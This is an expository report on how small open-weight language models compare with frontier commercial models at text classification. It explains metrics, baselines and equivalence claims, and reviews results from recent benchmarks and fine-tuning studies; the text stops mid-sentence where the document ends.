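# Small Language Models Against Frontier Models on Text Classification, and How to Tell Whether a Gap Is Real

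## What is compared: models, labels and scores

Text classification assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed list. The list may have two labels, as in a spam filter, or twenty, as when a political scientist codes speeches by topic. Traditionally, a researcher trains a model such as BERT on labelled examples of that one task. A large language model can classify texts without this training if the user describes the labels in ordinary words and asks it to choose one.

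A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the end and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers can classify texts with a company's strongest models, usually paying for each call over the internet, or with models small enough to run on a laptop. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, points out that local models avoid these fees, keep the data on the researcher's own machine, and make it easier to preserve the exact version used. It is harder to establish how much accuracy researchers lose by using them, partly because studies use the terms "small", "F1" and "match" differently.

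### Tasks and labels

AG News, a widely used test collection of news stories, has four labels: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) classes it as an objective task because a story's content mostly determines its label. Few readers would dispute that a report on a central bank raising interest rates belongs under Business.

Sarcasm is harder, because the literal words and the intended meaning differ. In *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022) asked writers to supply their own sarcastic texts, reasoning that an outside reader can only record how a text came across. One tweet in their collection, iSarcasmEval, begins "Gotta love people who follow you and unfollow". The writer's plain rewording begins "I dislike people". Of the 1,400 texts in the English test set for sarcasm detection, 200 are sarcastic.

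Deciding whether a request to a chatbot is harmful is also classification, and here the labels depend on somebody's policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes a family of filters from Alibaba's model-building team that label requests as safe, controversial or unsafe. The training data pair "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the filter does not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. A user can count controversial requests as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For the 8-billion-parameter filter, this choice alone changes F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, by 14 or 15 points on two benchmarks. Going from strict to loose raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis.

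### Two ways to get a label out of a language model

The first way to get a label from a model is to have it write one. Guo and colleagues used a typical template, which contained an instruction to choose exactly one label, the text to classify, the list of labels, and a required reply format of "Answer:" followed by the label. A program then parses the reply by searching it for a permitted label. If it finds none, the output is unusable.

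A variant compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers, instead of having it write one. Accuracy can then depend on whether the probabilities are for answer letters or for the full text of the answers. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) tested both methods with Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and science, without training the models on the tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% by letter and 59.2% by full text, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7% by letter and 51.8% by full text. These tasks are not text classification in the strict sense, but in text classification too, accuracy depends on both the model and the method used to read its answer.

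The second way replaces the writing with a small trained output layer, often called a classification head. The network turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers $s(x)$, its internal state at the last token. The layer computes one score per class from that list and converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*:

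$$z = W s(x) + b, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

$W$ has one row per class, and training determines the values of $W$ and $b$. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, so it is always a permitted label and needs no parsing. The layer is tiny compared with the rest of the model. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter for chatbot responses, $W$ has two rows of 1,024 numbers, and the model beneath it has 0.8 billion parameters. Its predecessor generated labels as text. The developers switched to a classification layer because they wanted a label after every token of a response, and generating each one as text would have multiplied the computation.

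Qwen built filters that write the label and filters with an output layer, which allows a rough comparison. At 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the versions that write the label average 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 F1 on English requests, while the versions with an output layer average 86.3, 89.1 and 88.3. These averages use the better of strict and loose mode on each benchmark, which raises the scores of both designs. The two designs were also trained differently, so the differences of up to 1.8 points can't be attributed to the output layer alone.

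### Small, open-weight and frontier models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so they can run the model on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as parameters that set the strength of connections in the network. Open-weight models can be large; DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters.

Researchers don't agree on how large a small model can be. Sood and Savelka cite studies that set the limit at 5, 9 and roughly 30 billion parameters, and they call models below about 3 billion "tiny". *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, puts the limit near 20 billion. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) uses 7 billion, and also mentions a relative definition, under which a small model is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day. In this report, a small model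 has up to roughly 35 billion parameters and runs on one computer.

Memory explains most of these thresholds. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes for its parameters alone. Storing them at lower precision, called quantization, reduces that figure. Hilbig ran a four-bit version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 31B on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Models with similar parameter counts can also differ in speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per call. On Hilbig's laptop, it typically labelled 500 texts in about 5 minutes, while Gemma 4 31B took 29 minutes.

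A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at the time of a study, so which models qualify changes over time. Frontier models are usually sold through a commercial service. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 between December 2025 and February 2026, and Hilbig ran gpt-5.5 in May 2026; both are older than the strongest models of December 2026. The companies that sell frontier models also sell cheaper models that are not frontier models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compares open-weight models with two of these, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, so a narrow gap in that paper is not evidence about frontier models. Guo and colleagues even count GPT-4o-mini as a small model.

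Providers almost always keep parameter counts secret, as Nikolić (2026) observes in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how large a commercial model is, or tell whether its lead comes from its size or from better data and training. Nikolić estimates size indirectly, from how accurately a model predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The estimates track true size closely on 19 open-weight models ($R^2 = 0.95$), but for commercial models they are only lower bounds. Most studies of small against frontier models therefore compare a model of known size with one of unknown size.

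### Prompting and fine-tuning

In zero-shot prompting, the model gets instructions and the text to label, with no solved examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before giving the label. Guo and colleagues did this by appending "Let's think step by step".

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Further training on $N$ labelled examples of the task adjusts the parameters so that the correct labels $y_i$ become more probable, which means making this quantity as small as possible:

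$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Many studies freeze the original parameters and train only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained as few as 12.2 million parameters for Llama 3.2 3B, equal to about 0.4% of the model's 3.2 billion. A study that compares a fine-tuned small model with a zero-shot frontier model measures the effect of fine-tuning as well as the difference between the models.

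### Accuracy, F1 and the commonest label

Every score starts from a test set of items, each a text with a reference label that counts as correct. Take one class, say "harmful", as the positive class. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the model flags, false positives (FP) are false alarms, false negatives (FN) are misses, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it leaves alone. Then:

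$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. Macro F1 computes F1 for each of the $n$ classes in turn and takes the plain average:

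$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_{1,i}$$

A point is one percentage point of accuracy, or 0.01 of F1.

Now suppose 10 of 100 items are positive. Model A flags 4 of them and no negative items. Model B flags 9 of them and also flags 9 negative items. A third model, used as a baseline, gives every item the most common label, negative.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1, positive class | Macro F1 |
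|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 94% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Model A is 4 points ahead of model B on accuracy but 7 points behind on F1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives F1 as twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags raised plus the number of items that should have been flagged. That is 8/14 for A and 18/28 for B. Which model is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and F1 does not measure that. A harm filter that misses six in ten harmful requests may be useless even if it raises no false alarms.

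The mix of classes matters as much as the metric. If the test set has 50 positives in 100, and each model catches the same share of positives and raises false alarms at the same rate as before, Model B reaches 90% accuracy and an F1 of 0.90. Model A's F1 stays at 0.57, but its accuracy falls to 70%, so it goes from leading B on accuracy to trailing by 20 points.

The last row of the table is a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts the most common label. Any accuracy figure should be reported with this baseline, because even a useful model may not beat it. Model B is useful, yet its accuracy is exactly the same as the baseline's. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) examines how class sizes affect accuracy, using a simulated model that gives the right label with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses in proportion to the class sizes. If that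 probability is 50%, the model's expected accuracy is 75% on two equal classes and 91% on a 90-to-10 split.

This also happens with real data. On the 1,400 test items of iSarcasmEval, always answering "not sarcastic" gives an accuracy of 85.7%. Guo and colleagues report 60 accuracies on that test set, from nine models with up to seven prompting methods each, and 58 of them are lower than that. GPT-5.2, asked directly for a label, gets 82.8%. It does detect sarcasm, since its macro F1 is 0.75 against 0.46 for the constant answer, but someone who read only the accuracies would conclude that it can't.

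"F1" without further description is ambiguous. For sarcasm detection, Abu Farha and colleagues rank systems by F1 on the sarcastic class alone, and Guo and colleagues report macro F1 on the same test set. Always answering "not sarcastic" scores 0 on sarcastic-class F1 and 0.46 on macro F1, so the two sets of results cannot be ranked together. Hilbig uses positive-class F1 for yes-or-no tasks, an average over labels for tasks where an item can have several, and macro F1 for the rest. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report micro F1, which pools all decisions before computing the score and equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label.

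### No difference, not much worse, equivalent

When a small model scores level with a frontier model or slightly below it, authors tend to call the two "comparable", which can mean any of three claims. Let $d$ be the small model's true score minus the frontier model's, and let $m$ be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as a match, fixed in advance.

"No difference was detected" means that the data are compatible with $d = 0$, though they may also be compatible with many other values. A study with 50 test items will usually detect no difference even between models several points apart, so this claim is easiest to make when there is little evidence. "The small model is not much worse" means that $d > -m$, so the small model may be better. "The two are equivalent" means that $d$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. The last two claims need evidence that rules out values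 of $d$ outside these ranges, and each has its own test.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared Llama 3.2 3B, fitted with an output layer, with the larger Mistral 7B, trained to write the label, on a collection of patents. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.24$), and the 95% interval for the smaller model's advantage ran from −1.0 to +5.0 points of F1. They summarise their results as "matches or exceeds". If they had fixed a margin of 2 points beforehand, the interval would support "not much worse", because it stays above −2, but not equivalence, because an advantage of 5 points is still possible. With a margin of half a point, it would support neither.

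Hilbig also uses "match or exceed" when counting the tasks on which the best local model's observed F1 is at least as high as the best commercial model's. A difference of a thousandth of a point can therefore determine whether a task is counted.

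## Prompted small models against commercial models

Hilbig's "match or exceed" count comes from a benchmark of 34 political science tasks, run in May 2026. In one task, the model decides whether a tweet is about content moderation. In others, it sorts terrorist attacks into nine types or assigns statements from party platforms to one of 21 policy topics. Thirty-one of the tasks have 500 items each, and the other three have 320, 312 and 293.

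Hilbig did not train any of the models on these tasks or tailor the instructions to any of them. The five local models were Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B. The four commercial models were OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and its much cheaper gpt-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Average scores on political science tasks

Averaged over the 34 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an F1 of 0.668, and gpt-5.5 came second with 0.660. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.648, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.647. Gemma 4 31B, the best small model, was 2.0 points behind the best commercial model and about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another commercial model. The choice of model within each group mattered more than the choice between groups, since gpt-5.4-nano was 2.8 points behind gpt-5.5 and Qwen3 14B was 4.0 points behind Gemma 4 31B.

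These averages depend on which 34 tasks Hilbig included. To see how much, Hilbig repeatedly drew 34 tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the differences each time. The 95% interval is 0.5 to 3.8 points for Sonnet's lead over Gemma 4 31B and −0.7 to 3.3 points for gpt-5.5's. Hilbig concludes that the average gaps are too small to rank the models reliably. That is fair for gpt-5.5, but there is reasonably good evidence that Sonnet is slightly better than Gemma on tasks like these.

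The gap is smaller on accuracy. Over the 33 tasks where accuracy has a common meaning, Sonnet averages 77.7% and Gemma 4 31B 77.0%, so part of Sonnet's lead on F1 probably comes from handling rare labels better.

Because a researcher can use a different model for each task, Hilbig also compared the best local model with the best commercial model on each task separately. The local average rises to 0.673 and the commercial average to 0.688, a gap of 1.5 points, and a local model comes first on 9 of the 34 tasks. Hilbig picked the best models after seeing the scores, so these averages are upper limits on what a researcher could get by choosing in advance. The results still show that the overall ranking is a poor guide to single tasks. Mistral Small 24B, for example, had the best score of all nine models on three tasks, although its average is 1.9 points below Gemma 4 31B's.

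Hilbig ran each model only once on each item, so the benchmark cannot show how much the scores would change on a second run. The local models also had reasoning switched off, while OpenAI's models could reason before answering.

### A wider gap in a newer comparison

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki tested Gemma 4 31B alongside newer commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They mainly studied models that return a probability for each permitted label and write no text. As baselines, they ran 19 ordinary language models with the same zero-shot prompts on 18 social science tasks, with at most 500 items per task. They used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

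Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median macro F1 on those 15 tasks, 0.669, against 0.611 for Gemma 4 31B. Two models' medians can come from different tasks, so the average of their task-by-task differences is more informative. By that measure, Gemma trails Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7.5 points, Opus 5 by 6.5, Fable 5.1 by 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three GPT-5.6 versions in the study, by 4.7. Gemma scores higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on only one of the 15 tasks.

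These leads are two to four times as large as Sonnet's lead in Hilbig's benchmark. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of tasks or of commercial models, rather than from commercial models improving over the summer. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already available in the spring, and it leads Gemma by 6.2 points on the same 15 tasks.

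Gemma was much cheaper, even though Ibrahim and Zaki paid an outside service to run it. Labelling 1,000 texts cost about 5 cents with Gemma, 86 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $7.90 with Fable 5.1, which was not the most accurate model.

### The number of labels

Averages are of limited use to someone who needs to know whether small models keep up on a particular task. Hilbig grouped tasks by complexity, based on the number of labels and the length of the instructions, which researchers can check beforehand. Low-complexity tasks have fewer than three labels in actual use and a short prompt. High-complexity tasks have at least eight labels in actual use or ask for several yes-or-no answers about each text. The rest are of medium complexity.

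On low-complexity tasks, the best commercial model averages 0.740 and the best local model 0.735. On high-complexity tasks, they average 0.605 and 0.555, so the commercial model's lead grows from half a point to 5 points. Across all 34 tasks, the correlation between the number of labels in use and the size of this lead is about 0.50, so the number of labels accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the lead. With only 34 tasks, the correlation is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

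Hilbig's list of tasks and winners allows a more detailed count, here by the number of labels in each task's scheme:

| Labels | Tasks | Local model best | Commercial model best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 12 | 0 | 12 |

On tasks with two labels, local and commercial models are almost even. On tasks with seven or more, a commercial model always comes first, though in one case it is the cheap gpt-5.4-nano. If the nine local wins had been distributed across tasks at random, all nine would have been among the 22 tasks with five or fewer labels only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known. The pattern also isn't smooth in the middle rows.

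The benchmark also contains exceptions. Deciding whether a political sentence expresses a causal relation is a yes-or-no task, yet Hilbig lists causal relations among the areas where commercial models have the largest advantages.

The number of labels is a much weaker predictor of Ibrahim and Zaki's results. Across their 15 main tasks, its rank correlation with Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead over Gemma 4 31B is only about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with so few tasks. The table gives the four largest and four smallest leads.

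| Task | Labels | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, single messages | 7 | 0.539 | 0.724 | 18.5 |
| Ideology, whole media articles | 3 | 0.646 | 0.826 | 18.0 |
| Change in a word's meaning | 2 | 0.705 | 0.849 | 14.4 |
| Emotion | 6 | 0.449 | 0.565 | 11.6 |
| Toxicity prediction | 2 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 2.8 |
| Empathy | 3 | 0.252 | 0.271 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0.804 | 0.821 | 1.7 |
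| Ideology, passages from books | 3 | 0.646 | 0.632 | −1.4 |

Two ideology tasks, each with three labels, are at opposite ends of the table. One difference is that the task where the small model trails furthest uses whole documents, while the other uses short passages. The small model also trails by 9.8 points on the only other whole-document task, which matches characters to one of 114 stock types. Long texts may be harder for the small model, but two tasks are too few to tell.

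Random guessing would score 0.333 on empathy, so neither model can do the task as the prompt describes it. The small gap between them would be a good result for the small model only if the commercial model did well.

Results on argument classification are also the opposite of what the number of labels would lead one to expect. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and nine open-weight models on two collections. UKP contains sentences on eight controversial topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and the model labels each sentence as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. Args.me pairs each argument with a thesis, and the model only chooses between for and against.

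The small model that did best was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. On UKP, which has three labels, its accuracy was 76.1% against 78.0% for GPT-5.2. On Args.me, which has two, it was 86.2% against 91.9%. The gap is three times as large on the task with fewer labels. The collections differ in other ways, of course. UKP sentences come without a stated thesis, and some of its reference labels are open to dispute, which may hold down the score of the better model. (Accuracy is the safer measure for this study, because its F1 tables disagree: one gives gpt-oss-20b 0.548 on UKP and another gives 0.731.)

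### Finding an error and naming it

The cleanest test of the effect of labels would keep the texts the same and change only the question. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, June 2026) comes close. Its benchmark contains step-by-step answers that ten language models wrote to questions about supplied passages. Human annotators judged whether the passage supports each step and assigned each unsupported step one of four error types, such as contradicting the passage or attaching a fact to the wrong person. The error types differ between factual and logic questions. The test set has 437 answers with 2,044 steps.

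Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 81.5 F1 at finding unsupported steps and Gemma 4 31B scores 77.5, a gap of 4.0 points. They score 72.1 and 58.5 macro F1 at naming the error type, a gap of 13.6 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are competitive at detecting errors but lag at detailed diagnosis.

That fits Hilbig's finding, but the other results make it less convincing as a general rule. GPT-5.4 scores 58.4 at naming the error type, practically the same as Gemma, so the large lead is Gemini 3.1 Pro's and not shared by commercial models in general. The gap also varies greatly between the two sources of logic questions, although both use the same four labels. Gemini leads Gemma by 26.8 points on questions from LogiQA, which draws on civil service exams, but by only 3.3 on questions from ReClor, which draws on admission tests for business and law schools. Part of that difference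 may be chance, but the number of labels can't explain it.

Pham and colleagues' choice of test items may also have widened the gap. To make the test difficult, they picked answers on which three open-weight models had disagreed. Two of those models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, were later tested themselves, and the third was another Gemma 4 model. The selection favours items that are hard for these models and their close relatives. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not used in the selection, so its lead on ordinary items could be smaller.

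### Long instructions and missing ones

Hilbig's benchmark can't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of longer instructions, because the two nearly always occur together. All 12 tasks with seven or more labels have a long codebook, the document that tells human coders what each label means. These codebooks run from 47 to 126 lines, while 21 of the other 22 tasks have a prompt of 15 to 35 lines.

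The only exception to this pattern is sorting news stories about US protests into four types with a long codebook, where a small model, Qwen3 14B, scored highest. This suggests that long instructions alone don't make small models perform worse than commercial ones, but it is only one task, and the highest F1 was just 0.499.

Pham and colleagues provide better evidence. In one experiment, they removed the descriptions of the error types from the prompt and asked only whether each step was supported. Gemma 4 31B fell from 77.5 to 68.8 F1, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.6 to 68.7. Gemma's drop was about twice its gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pham and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a commercial model, so it is unclear whether the descriptions help small models more than large ones.

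A prompt can also leave out a rule that the task depends on. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, March 2026) uses decisions experts made when compiling reviews of 15 groups of drugs. The model reads an article's abstract and decides whether the review should include it. The task has only two labels, but it is hard because the experts rejected articles for reasons such as the wrong patient population or study design, while the prompts asked more generally about relevance and quality. A model could not know from the instructions which populations or designs were wrong.

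Proboszcz and Cichosz had each model give every article a probability of inclusion, then ranked the articles by that probability. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of articles that belong in the review, which averages 0.19 over the 15 tasks. In the final comparison, each prompt also contained three solved examples, chosen for their similarity to the article being classified.

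Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.495 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.485. The two commercial models scored lower, GPT-4.1 nano at 0.439 and GPT-4.1 mini at 0.335. A naive Bayes classifier, which learns from word counts in labelled articles, reached 0.499. Since a method that cannot follow instructions did as well as every language model in the comparison, the task probably makes little use of what language models have learned, so differences between them could easily disappear.

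These results also do not show that small models can match frontier models, because GPT-4.1 mini and nano are cheaper commercial models. Their scores also look odd, because nano beats the larger mini on all 15 tasks. Proboszcz and Cichosz chose the prompt, the examples and the way of reading the answers based on average results across the four open-weight models in their study. They then used the same set-up for the commercial models, which it may have suited less well.

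### Background knowledge

Larger models can store more facts, so small models might fall behind on tasks that require background knowledge. Hilbig's results are compatible with this. The tasks where commercial models lead by the most include some about policy domains and political events, and several of these use published coding schemes that political scientists have used for years. If a model's training data included such a scheme, the model could apply it better than the prompt alone would allow.

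Other results don't fit so well. Identifying features of Indian English seems to require specialist knowledge, and the task has more labels than any other in Ibrahim and Zaki's study except one with 114 labels. Gemma 4 31B still scored 0.548 on it, 5.0 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2.7 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

None of these studies measured how much knowledge a task requires, so the explanation remains a guess. The links with the number of labels and the length of the codebook are only correlations. Researchers could test all three factors separately. They could take one set of texts, merge 21 topics into seven and then into two, and run each version with a short and a long codebook. To test knowledge, they could replace a well-known coding scheme with an invented one of the same size. Without such tests, a researcher with a 20-label task has reason to expect a gap of several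 points but no good way to predict its size.

### How small is too small

The small models that come close to commercial ones mostly have 20 to 35 billion parameters, the upper end of the range. Performance can fall quickly below that size. In Pham and colleagues' results on finding unsupported steps, Gemma 4 31B scores 77.5 F1, but Qwen3 14B scores 56.6, Qwen3 8B 49.6 and Llama 3.1 8B 45.8. The last three models are also older, so size is not the only difference.

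Comparing models from the same family gives a clearer picture. On UKP, Pietroń and colleagues measured the following accuracies for Llama 3.1:

| Parameters | Accuracy on UKP |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 53.5% |
| 8 billion | 65.4% |
| 70 billion | 70.9% |

Pietroń and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, which scores 33.3%. Always giving the most common label, "no argument", scores about 56%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scores lower than that.

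Size is a poor predictor of performance across model families. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b beats Llama 3.3 70B by 3.6 points on UKP and 5.4 on Args.me. Unlike the Llama models, it has a built-in reasoning mode, which may partly explain the gap. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Gemma 4 31B has a slightly higher median than Qwen3 235B, 0.611 against 0.604, although Qwen3 has more than seven times as many parameters. Commercial models vary in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini scores 66.9 at finding unsupported steps, more than 10 points below Gemma 4 31B.

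On some tasks, much smaller models compare well with other open-weight models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) ranks 40 open-weight models by how well they recognise what a user wants from a request, for example to a bank's chatbot. Mistral 7B came first, and Qwen2.5-3B tied for fifth. The ranking includes only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how far they are from commercial ones.

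Even within a model family, the effect of size can depend on the metric. On the biomedical articles, Llama 3.1 8B narrowly beat the 70-billion-parameter version on AUPRC, but Proboszcz and Cichosz found that the larger model was better on all their other measures, including accuracy and F1.

### Asking the same question four ways

A small model is cheap enough that researchers can ask it about each text several times. Pietroń and colleagues tested this with four prompts that differed in how fully they explained the task and whether they asked for a word or a single letter in reply. After each answer $q_i$, the model also rated its certainty $c_i$ from 0 to 100%. The final label is the one with the most votes, $V(q)$. If labels tie, the one with the highest total certainty, $S(q)$, wins:

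$$V(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[q_i = q], \qquad S(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[q_i = q]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[q_i = q]$ is 1 if prompt $i$ produced the label $q$, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the accuracy of the vote with the average accuracy of the four prompts used individually.

| | UKP, single prompts | UKP, vote | Args.me, single prompts | Args.me, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
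| gpt-oss-20b | 76.1% | 79.7% | 86.2% | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 80.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

Voting helps all three models, especially the open-weight ones. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2 shrinks from 1.9 to 0.7 points on UKP and from 5.7 to 4.2 on Args.me. On UKP, the larger gpt-oss-120b, which is too big to count as a small model here, overtakes GPT-5.2 by 1.7 points. The standard errors of those two scores are 0.6 and 1.1 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

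Part of the gain comes from the choice of baseline. The single-prompt figure is an average over good and bad prompts, and a vote can outweigh one bad prompt. A researcher who had already found the best of the four prompts would gain less from voting. Voting also takes eight requests per text, four for labels and four for certainty ratings. Averaged over all the models, the gain on UKP is 4.5 points when the ratings are used to break ties and 4.4 when ties are broken at random. Leaving out the ratings would therefore halve the number of requests with almost no loss of accuracy.

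## Small models trained on the task

The small models in the previous section worked from instructions alone. A researcher with labelled texts can also train a small model on them. Studies report the largest leads for small models over commercial ones when the small models are trained this way.

### From labelled examples to a classifier

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned general language patterns from large amounts of text. Many studies use encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a whole text into numbers but don't write replies. Most have 100 to 400 million parameters. The researcher adds an output layer with random initial values.

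Training then runs through the labelled texts in small batches. For a text with the correct label $y$, the slope of the loss $L = -\log p_y$ shows which way to move each label's score $z_c$, given its current probability $p_c$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is −0.7, and training raises the score strongly. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, and the score hardly changes. Carrying this calculation back through the network gives the adjustments for the parameters in earlier layers.

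An epoch is one pass through all the training texts. After too many epochs, a model starts to memorise those texts and gets worse on new ones, so researchers check it on a held-out set and keep the best version. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained three encoders for up to four epochs and found that they typically did best within the first. The held-out set has to be separate from the test set, because choosing a version by its test score would inflate that score.

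Researchers can train the output layer alone, add LoRA's small matrices, or adjust every parameter. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares these options on standard collections:

| Task | No training | Output layer only | LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 93.0 | 87.9 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| News topic (AG News) | 87.9 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 81.7 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
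| Type of question (TREC) | 64.4 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 96.6 |

Training a new output layer on TREC adds 29 points while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The model's internal representations already separated the question types, so training only had to map them to TREC's six labels. On film reviews, ordinary words such as "good" and "bad" describe the labels well, so a new output layer could add little.

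### Why training can beat size

A label's name rarely gives the full rule for using it. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) sorted survey comments at Walmart into 16 topics. GPT-3.5 put the comment "Snack" under "No Complaint", but the correct label was "Benefits", because the company counts providing snacks as a benefit. It also put "Train on the equipment" under "Equipment" instead of "Development". A larger model can't work out such conventions from the label names, but a small model can learn them from labeled examples, along with the annotators' habits.

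RoBERTa, trained on 21,000 comments, reached an F1 of 96, while GPT-3.5 scored 79 without examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the problem of unstated conventions still affects newer models.

Large models also benefit from training on the task. In *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025), a study of humour, GPT-4 scored 0.505 macro F1 without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.852, which was not significantly different from the score of fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa's large lead over the GPT-4 that wasn't fine-tuned therefore came mostly from training, and its small size was no advantage in itself.

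### How many labels it takes

Two studies set the pattern for later comparisons. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared RoBERTa with prompted models such as LLaMA on 16 datasets and found that fine-tuning could still beat prompting. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) found that fine-tuned models could also beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on four tasks, with the widest gaps on the more specialised ones.

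Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) measured how many labelled texts small models need to overtake prompted models. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, they trained BERT and RoBERTa on growing numbers of texts, from 10 up to the full training set, and compared them with six prompted models, which included Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini.

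Each fine-tuning experiment was repeated 100 times, each time with a new split of the data, a new sample of labelled texts, new starting values for the output layer and a new training order. Two runs with the same number of labels can therefore produce classifiers of quite different quality.

Pecher and colleagues used this spread to define two break-even points. The average break-even is the number of labels $n$ at which the small model's mean macro F1, $\bar F_s(n)$, passes the prompted model's mean, $\bar F_p$. The cautious break-even also takes the standard deviations across runs, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$, into account:

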